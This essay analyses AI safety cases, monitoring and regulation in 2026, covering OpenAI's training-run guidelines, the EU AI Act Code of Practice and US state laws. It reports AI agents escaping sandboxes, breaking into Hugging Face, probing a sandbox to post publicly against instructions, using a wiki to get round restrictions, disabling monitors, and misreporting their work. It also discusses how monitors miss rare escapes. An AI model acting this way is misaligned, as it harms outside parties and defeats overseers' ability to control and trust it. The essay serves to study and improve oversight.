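In June, Anthropic still rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its broader estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The increase at least shows that the estimate responds to evidence, but an assessment likely to reveal the problem should have given some warning earlier. In simulations in the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) also found alignment failures among a group of models that included Mythos Preview and models from five other developers.

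Outside review of the August report remained optional. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an external review but had not done so. METR (2026) thinks that repeatedly assessing a whole company is more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. Mythos Preview illustrates why, since Anthropic's staff were already giving it real work, and discovering its worst behaviour, before any customer had used it.

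## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

A safety review timed for public release can come too late, as it would have for Mythos Preview. OpenAI proposes to make the argument for safety earlier still, before and during a model's training. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, while it was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, agents running on them escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to do better on the test.

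### A model that does not exist yet

A developer deciding whether to release a model can test the model itself. Before a training run, the developer has only a plan, a set of training tasks and the record of earlier models. It can test checkpoints during the run, but training keeps changing the model, so findings about one checkpoint may not hold for later ones. A safety case for training therefore has to cover a series of models, some of them more capable than any the developer has tested, and state what would make the developer stop the run.

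Earlier models can be a poor guide to later ones. In July OpenAI described a model that had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The guidelines for its task said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the guidelines, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post there. Previous models had found no weakness and given up. Their failure did not prove that the sandbox was secure, because it partly reflected how soon they stopped trying.

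The people at risk are different too. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and gained nothing from it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks a company should train a model only if it can guarantee that the model won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did. That is closer to how engineers treat residual risk, but the condition is hard to meet because nobody can confidently put a limit on the damage from a model that does not exist yet.

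In 2024, Buhl and colleagues already included training among the decisions that a safety case could support. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not placed any model at that level when the July agents escaped.

### Three claims and three approvals

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually a program, rewards successful attempts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model inside or outside the company. The guidelines group the safeguards under alignment training, containment and monitoring, which correspond to three claims in a safety case.

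| Claim | Evidence OpenAI proposes to gather | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not teach the model to misbehave | Checks on training tasks and graders, and alignment tests | Graders reward cheating that nobody noticed, or the model recognises the tests |
| A model that misbehaves cannot get out | Attacks on the sandbox by checkpoints from training runs | The attacks miss a gap |
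| If it gets out, someone will stop it before it does serious harm | Live monitoring, tamper-proof records and automatic pauses | The monitors don't recognise the behaviour, or nobody acts on an alert |

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the first claim is a trustworthiness argument and the other two are control arguments. OpenAI would track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress.

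A real escape had tested the control arguments on 20 September, nine days before OpenAI published the guidelines. A model in training exploited a gap in the network settings to reach the internet and query a public chatbot. The sandbox failed even though OpenAI had recently paused some of its RL training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring, the second layer of protection, flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Although the monitoring worked, a safety case written on 19 September would have contained a false claim about the sandbox.

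The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must all approve a run, so any of them can veto it. The guidelines also call for dissents written as "pre-mortems", which set out in advance how a run might go wrong, and for accountability, audits and a scale for escalating incidents by severity. The three approvers most resemble the Ministry of Defence's "accountable person", but that person is separate from the contractor who writes the argument, whereas OpenAI fills both roles.

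OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November it was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports the view of David Robinson, who formerly worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than the aviation and nuclear industries, although losing control of an AI system could do more harm than a nuclear meltdown.

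The proposal is still mostly a list of good practices, which Buhl and colleagues would not count as a safety case. thezvi similarly doubts that the full list would make a sufficiently advanced model safe, but thinks it would be far better than current practice. The post would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, since the Nimrod's operators had years of fuel leaks to learn from before the fire.

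### From the sandbox to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the argument beyond training. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and each stage relies on a different mix of protections.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet | Containment and monitoring |
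| Internal use | Staff messages, code, internal systems and more of the internet | Alignment, system-level safeguards and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers give it access to | Alignment and system-level controls |

OpenAI relies on containment first because it cannot yet be sure how a model in training will behave. But a model has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and from then on OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour.

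The staged approach is weakest when a model moves from one stage to the next. A model that has never had live internet access has had little chance to misuse it, so a clean record in the sandbox is limited evidence about what it will do with access to staff messages and the web. For example, OpenAI's tests before internal use missed the behaviour of the model that posted to GitHub, which came to light only when staff used the model under monitoring, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored limited access. Internal use is therefore partly another test, and the review that permits it has to show that the company could contain a bad result.

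### Replaying the July escape

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring the company has expanded since July. To test it, OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded activity with the new monitors switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the company ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

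The replay was a fairly easy test. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for the July evaluations, and it concluded in its incident report that the safeguards it already used on commercial products would have detected the attack. Engineers had also studied the incident before they finished the new system.

Suppose an assessor thinks the new monitoring is equally likely to be broad, catching 90% of unfamiliar escapes, or narrow, catching 30%. Even a narrow system would probably catch an escape that its designers had studied. Say the chance is 95%, compared with 99% for a broad one. After a successful replay, the probability that the system is broad is

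0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The successful replay raised the assessor's probability from 50% to 51%. If the system had missed the July escape, the probability would have fallen to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%. OpenAI was right to run the replay because a failure would have exposed a serious problem, but the success is very weak evidence about unknown incidents.

The September escape is better evidence because it was a new event. On the same assumptions, catching it would raise the probability of a broad system from 51% to about 76%. But this assumes there was only one escape to catch. If there were five, even the narrow system would have an 83% chance of catching at least one, and OpenAI might not know about the rest.

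People outside a company sometimes find what its monitors miss. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a message board for getting round restrictions. Two outside researchers found the 15,000 edits by searching the internet. The episode dates from May, before the new monitoring, but it shows that a large amount of misbehaviour can take an unexpected form.

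OpenAI looks for such surprises with simulated attacks and red-teaming. An assessor learns more from these than from a replay if the attackers didn't help design the monitors. OpenAI also runs a more thorough check on a random 5% of the activity that its first, cheapest check does not flag. If the second check found two real problems in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the first had missed about 40 in all. This works well for common problems, but a single dangerous episode that got past the first check would have a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, and the second check might not recognise it even if it were sampled.

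The July agents also had no monitor to avoid, but a future model might adapt to one. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests.

The 30-hour lead is useful only if somebody acts on the alert. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed models reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It says it can then stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

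On that timetable, OpenAI would have stopped the July agents about an hour after they escaped, with 29 hours to spare. The replay can't show that people would have followed the rule, and an hour might be too long for a faster attack. The off switch also needs testing, since Robinson cites a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

### Can a company judge its own case?

OpenAI writes the safety case, reviews it and decides whether to proceed. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticises OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the committee can supposedly halt a release. That power is a stronger check than a veto held by managers, provided the committee hears about problems in time.

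The Head of Safety's veto may be less independent than it looks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes a July reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. The interim head of safety systems reports to her. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. It may well do so, but the new structure also means that someone who might need to stop a research project reports to an executive responsible for research.

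Written dissents depend on staff feeling free to disagree. In October, OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, including Mikita Balesni, who had earlier helped sketch safety cases for scheming. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The three warned that the decision could discourage others from speaking openly, which could happen even if OpenAI's account of its reasons is accurate.

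Outsiders can provide some of the missing scrutiny. In November OpenAI gave four organisations access to assess its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says this falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

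Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because they won't have solved the problems of security and scheming. He also doubts that a company unable to make a strong case would slow down on its own. Like Leveson, he expects that having to argue for safety will make people think less clearly, and he would rather they looked for evidence of danger and reported the risks.

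Joshua Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, has found the opposite. He expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking, and says that working on safety cases led him to consider faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Feakins and colleagues likewise treat a safety case as a way to think about safety from development onwards. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. The disagreement about how safety cases affect researchers therefore rests largely on people's differing experiences, and OpenAI's pre-mortems are a sensible precaution if Greenblatt is right.

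The evidence for his prediction about companies is mixed. OpenAI stopped training on its own initiative in August and again in September. But the September halt lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI resumed training while it still regarded a rigorous safety case as something to work towards.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Greenblatt also worries that people may build tests that would support a safety case if they went well but would change nothing if they went badly. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests went badly. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal (as quoted by thezvi) that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pressing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

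Reviews at OpenAI can therefore block a model, at least from release. The decision also had a commercial cost, because Anthropic was selling a strong new model and OpenAI had planned to respond. But these faults would also have annoyed customers. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so it kept most of what it had paid for. A refusal would be stronger evidence if the model were safe enough to please customers and dangerous mainly to outsiders.

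The decision also came after training, when most of the risk to outsiders that the September guidelines address had already passed. A closer precedent is the largest RL run OpenAI had planned for the summer. In August OpenAI kept that run on hold while it trained smaller models to check their behaviour and test its safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be a Critical hacking risk prompted the delay, more than a month before OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases.

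## Evaluations as evidence of legal compliance

OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own standards, but in the European Union it must also comply with the AI Act. The Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce the risks they find, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2026. Companies therefore use evaluations as evidence that they have met a legal duty, which is different from claiming that a model is safe.

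### What a provider must evaluate

The Act applies its strictest rules to providers (roughly, developers) of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model is classed this way by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The providers' main duty, set out in *Article 55* (the Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text), is to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks.

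Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) give the details in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They led the independent experts the Commission appointed to draft the Code's safety chapter. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways. Following the Code is also not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

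The full text of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to assess four risks for every covered model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation on a large scale. They must also look for other risks. The Code covers many of the weaknesses in evaluations described in earlier sections.

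| Weakness | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Testers don't bring out a model's full ability | Match the efforts of the attackers in the risk scenario |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Use methods that minimise deception during tests |
| Safeguards give way under attack | Test them against jailbreaks and further training |
| Results don't carry over to real use | Show external validity, for example by recording how the test differs from real conditions |
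| Testers are in a hurry | Allow enough time (at least 20 business days suits most evaluations) |
| The developer marks its own work | Use independent outside evaluators as well |

A provider may skip the outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model may be one that was already on sale when the Code appeared in July 2025, so it need not have had an outside evaluation itself. A provider may also skip the outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

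### The model report, and who accepts the risk

A signatory sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

In the report, the provider must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, in effect listing some defeaters in advance. The report comes close to a safety case as Buhl and colleagues define it, because the provider has to explain why its evidence is enough. The public may see only a summary of the report.

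The AI Office also receives at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to check it. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five samples showed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need 29 in total to bring that chance below 5%.

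Under the Code, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sets and explains its own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and may go ahead only if the model meets them. It can estimate risk in terms as loose as "moderate" or "critical". As in the goal-setting regimes for oil platforms, the law leaves the company to argue that the risk is acceptable, but the provider does not need the AI Office's approval before release. Two providers could therefore reach opposite decisions about equally risky models and both comply.

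cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, believes a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code is less strict and lets a provider release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI defended releasing GPT-6 Astra on those grounds.

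### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to overrule a provider's judgment. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that it can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it can also order a company to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

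So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In late August it sent its first requests for information, about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions in November, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

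Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware of their model's involvement. Virkkunen pointed out that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, so the effectiveness of this duty depends on their monitoring.

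Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a claim by Bloomberg's sources that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission says it has sent only requests for information and is assessing the replies. It has not announced that either company broke the law.

### OpenAI's practice, restated for regulators

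OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices meet the "baseline legal requirements" of the EU Code and California's frontier AI law. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go further than the law. The new framework borrows heavily from the Preparedness Framework, but its structure follows the Code.

| What the Code requires | What OpenAI's document commits to |
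|---|---|
| Justify why the risk is acceptable, and state when the justification would fail | OpenAI records both |
| Allow a safety margin | OpenAI treats one-time test results as a lower limit on ability, and has assumed that a model crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out |
| Define measurable risk tiers for all four risks | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and none for manipulation |
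| Use outside evaluators, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Update the report on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions | OpenAI decides every six months whether an update is needed, using similar exceptions |

The document is only a public summary of what OpenAI gives the AI Office, so the fuller version may close some of these gaps. The document says only that outside organisations "may" test models, but they did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI also argues that monitoring for manipulation after release works better than testing for it beforehand. This is plausible because the effect of an influence campaign depends on who sees it, but the Code includes manipulation among the risks for which providers must define tiers.

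A newer problem concerns OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so that the provider decides in advance what to do if the model reaches it. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. That threshold has almost the same definition as Tier 3, the top cyber tier in OpenAI's May text, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier and may have done so in the version it sends to Brussels.

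### When is it fair to require an evaluation?

The EU law principle of proportionality limits what regulators can demand. A measure must be suitable for its aim and necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. After a series of AI Office workshops, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to testing AI models in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Some of them work at the AI Office, but they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper is not official guidance.

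An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues say it should be realistic, specific to the risk, scientifically rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect differences between models. A test that every model passes lacks that sensitivity. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation gives the regulator at least as much information with a smaller burden. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, as well as intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Finally, the regulator weighs the information against the burden, and may accept a less informative test if the burden of the more informative one is too great.

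One example that Mougan and colleagues discuss is HonestCyberEval, which addresses the risk that an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The test gives the model the pieces of code that contain planted flaws, which makes the task much easier than a real attack. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, so failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger. HonestCyberEval is also cheap to run. The regulator would learn more from two more realistic tests, BountyBench and CyberGym, but they cost more, so HonestCyberEval meets the requirement of necessity as a first check.

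Whether it is the right balance depends on what the regulator already believes about the model. Take some invented numbers. A dangerous model passes HonestCyberEval 95% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time, because of the help. If the regulator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, a failure lowers this to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.008

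or 0.8%. A pass raises it to 26%, which would justify a more demanding test. If the cheap test costs €5,000 and the demanding one €200,000, a regulator that requires the second only after a pass imposes an average cost of about €78,000. The price of this saving is a 0.5% chance that a dangerous model fails the first test and escapes the second.

If the regulator thinks a model is 90% likely to be dangerous, the same failure would still leave a 39% chance of danger. Starting with the cheap test would also save little, since the model would probably pass it and then need the more demanding, expensive test anyway. The regulator should require the demanding test from the start.

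HonestCyberEval would probably provide no new information about GPT-6 Astra, which did so well in OpenAI's own hacking tests that it would likely score near the maximum. Even an expensive test of its hacking skills might be hard to justify, because OpenAI already accepts that those skills make the model dangerous. A test of its safeguards would probably give the AI Office more information for the same burden.

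Real decisions will be less clear-cut, because nobody has measured these error rates and, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge, there is no single scale for informational value. Regulators will still have to use judgment. Under their approach, a regulator weighing the burden can consider how far the provider caused its own difficulties, so a company that has set itself a tight release date has a weaker claim that thorough testing would take too long.

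### Compliance without safety, and safety without compliance

A provider could do everything the Code requires and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic's alignment audit missed a model that researchers had trained to put flaws into code under certain conditions. If similar behavior arose naturally and the best available tests missed it, a provider that had tested thoroughly, brought in outsiders and reported its uncertainties honestly would probably have met its duties.

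The reverse is more common. Mondaq reports that the Commission sent some of its first requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Act requires these summaries from providers of general-purpose models, including models too weak to do serious harm. A company that does not publish one may be breaking the law, but that is not evidence that its model is dangerous.

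The break-in at Hugging Face may turn out to have caused harm without breaching the Act. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the incident. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. OpenAI's containment failed under either reading, so a finding that the Act did not apply would not be evidence that the containment had worked.

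### California, New York and Illinois

American states rely more on publication. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028.

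Under laws like California's, a company's own framework largely determines what counts as compliance, so a company that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a lot. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its promises. But if Illinois's auditors check only for broken promises, they will be doing what the UK Ministry of Defence calls a safety audit, which provides little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

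### How independent are the outsiders?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations but does not specify that outsiders must do them. The Code commits its signatories to use outsiders, subject to the two exceptions, but a company could decline to sign and try to show compliance in another way. Virkkunen therefore simplifies by calling outside testing an obligation under the Act, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) simplifies by describing it as only a recommendation.

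External evaluators often get too little time to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release and that it got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work in response. It made the disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, which is also the figure in the Code. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

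Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power. He says the companies can nearly dictate terms because evaluators need access and have no legal right to it. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, which is a demanding standard. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models but no other payment from them for its work. It has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Banning fees would not remove that reason. In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with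 Anthropic, promoting its tools to other firms. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

The Code partly protects outsiders who test a model already on the market. Signatories must give them free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. Except in unusual cases, a company can delay publication by no more than 30 business days. METR had no such guarantee for its pre-release report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

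### Proposals for shared standards

If each developer sets its own limits, a cautious one may lose customers to a less cautious one. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing voluntary promises to monitor their systems' abilities and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

Later in the year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide standards. The Greek technology publication Infocom, drawing on TechCrunch, describes two main principles. The first would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and people could adjust the limits as safety methods improve. The second, in effect a demand for safety cases, would require companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set level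 of capability. To pass the first level, companies would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models.

OpenAI favours using perplexity, combined with other evaluations, to set the levels. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. But the figure also depends on how a company splits the text into pieces. If one company's model predicts whole words and has a perplexity of 16, an equally good model from a company that splits every word into two pieces would have a perplexity of 4, because 4 × 4 = 16.

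OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also measures general ability, so a model could become much better at hacking without its perplexity changing much. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time to encourage a common measure, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot check them. Hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward ideas for legislation on the pace of AI development. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments should play.

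## Whether these practices are one kind of inquiry or several

An industry-wide standard like the one OpenAI has proposed would be easier to write if everyone who tests, defends or certifies a system were asking the same kind of question. The eight cases described so far leave that in doubt, first because they differ in what people claimed, to whom, and for what decision.

| Case | Decision | Claim | Audience |
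|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Keep the aircraft flying | Its risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable | The Ministry of Defence |
| Waymo's taxis | Run the service and extend it | They have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas | The public, regulators and researchers |
| METR's time horizon | None in particular | A model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people a given number of hours | Researchers, though investors and risk assessors use it too |
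| Cyberattacks | Release a model | It can't carry out serious attacks or, for GPT-6 Astra, its safeguards reduce the risk enough | Company leaders |
| Biological weapons | Add protections | Nobody can rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a weapon | Company leaders and the public |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Let staff and selected customers use the model | It is unlikely to pursue harmful aims of its own | Anthropic, outside reviewers and the public |
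| OpenAI's training runs | Start, continue or pause a run | The model won't learn to misbehave, or won't do serious harm if it does | The three people who must approve the run |
| EU AI Act | Accept a provider's report or act against the provider | The provider has tested its model properly and justified the remaining risk | The AI Office |

They also differ in their evidence and in what would overturn the verdict.

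| Case | Main evidence | Standard | Error most feared | What makes the verdict expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | A hazard log and 30 years of flying | As low as reasonably practicable | Leaving a fatal hazard uncontrolled | A modification, a new role or wear |
| Waymo's taxis | Crash and mileage records | The human crash rate | Mistaking a flattering baseline for safe driving | New software or a new city |
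| METR's time horizon | Runs on tasks that people have timed | One scoring rule for every model | A figure that doesn't reflect ability | Models outgrow the tasks |
| Cyberattacks | Simulated attacks and tests of safeguards | "Acceptable" or "sufficiently" reduced risk, with no number | Missing a dangerous ability or trusting a weak safeguard | A new version, better tools or a new jailbreak |
| Biological weapons | Expert tests, trends and uplift trials | Enough evidence to rule out serious help | Leaving a dangerous model unprotected | Evidence that rules out the danger |
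| Claude Mythos Preview | An audit, secrecy tests and monitored use | "Very low" risk | Clearing a model that hides its aims | New kinds of work or better concealment |
| OpenAI's training runs | Earlier models, checkpoints and attacks on the sandbox | Three approvals | An escape that harms outsiders | Further training or an escape |
| EU AI Act | A model report and a few sample outputs | The Act's duties, which the Code spells out | Accepting a report that leaves out a serious risk | Six months for the most capable models, or an incident |

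In every case, people observed a system or its predecessors on some occasions and drew a conclusion about other occasions. That conclusion depends on assumptions the observations don't establish, such as that next year's flying will resemble last year's, or that a model isn't hiding its abilities. A critic can therefore accept all the evidence and still find a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the conclusion.

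Some of the differences come from what testers are trying to show. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, separates two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the aim is to show that a system can do something or that nobody can make it do something. The other is whether its average or its worst behaviour matters. METR's time horizon describes what a model can do on average. AISI needed only a few successful runs to show that a model could complete a simulated attack, so the average hardly mattered. Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview had to support a much harder claim, that the model would not pursue harmful aims even in rare circumstances.

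Navaie compares this last kind of claim with commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI has no accident statistics to justify such a figure, so Navaie borrows only the principle that evidence should get stronger as the possible harm gets worse. That principle explains some of the variation in the tables, but it doesn't settle whether the eight cases are versions of one activity.

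### Fallible knowledge

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, give a reason to think these practices are one kind of inquiry. They argue that a safety claim is a claim to knowledge if a well-structured argument and evidence support it. The knowledge is "fallible" because the evidence, unlike a mathematical proof, never guarantees the conclusion.

They also separate the question of how safe is safe enough from whether a system meets that standard. Deciding how much stronger a lift's cables must be than the heaviest load is a value judgment. An engineer can then measure the cables and report a fact. On this view, a safety claim is factual because people made the value judgment when they set the requirement.

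Kaas and Habli count a true belief as knowledge only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs, which rules out lucky guesses. The Nimrod was unsafe, so nobody could have known it was safe. Suppose instead that its reviewers had approved the same careless paperwork for an aircraft that happened to have no serious faults. Their belief that it was safe would have been true, but they would not have known it was safe, because they would have approved a dangerous aircraft just as readily.

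Waymo's claim does well on this test. Two groups of researchers used different methods on largely public records, and both found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview is harder to assess because the result depends on which process one considers. If only 5% of models have harmful aims, an audit that approved every model without looking would produce a true belief 95% of the time, which makes it reliable in one sense but useless as a safety check. The relevant measure for safety is how often the process catches dangerous models, and Anthropic can estimate that only from a few models with planted flaws.

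Facts and values are also less clearly separated in the AI cases. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk without publishing a figure for how much risk would have been too much, so it made the value judgment and the factual claim in one step. Kaas and Habli admit in a footnote that values also influence how people interpret evidence, and claim only that facts and values can be separated in principle. A company could separate them in practice by publishing its risk limit before it judges the safeguards.

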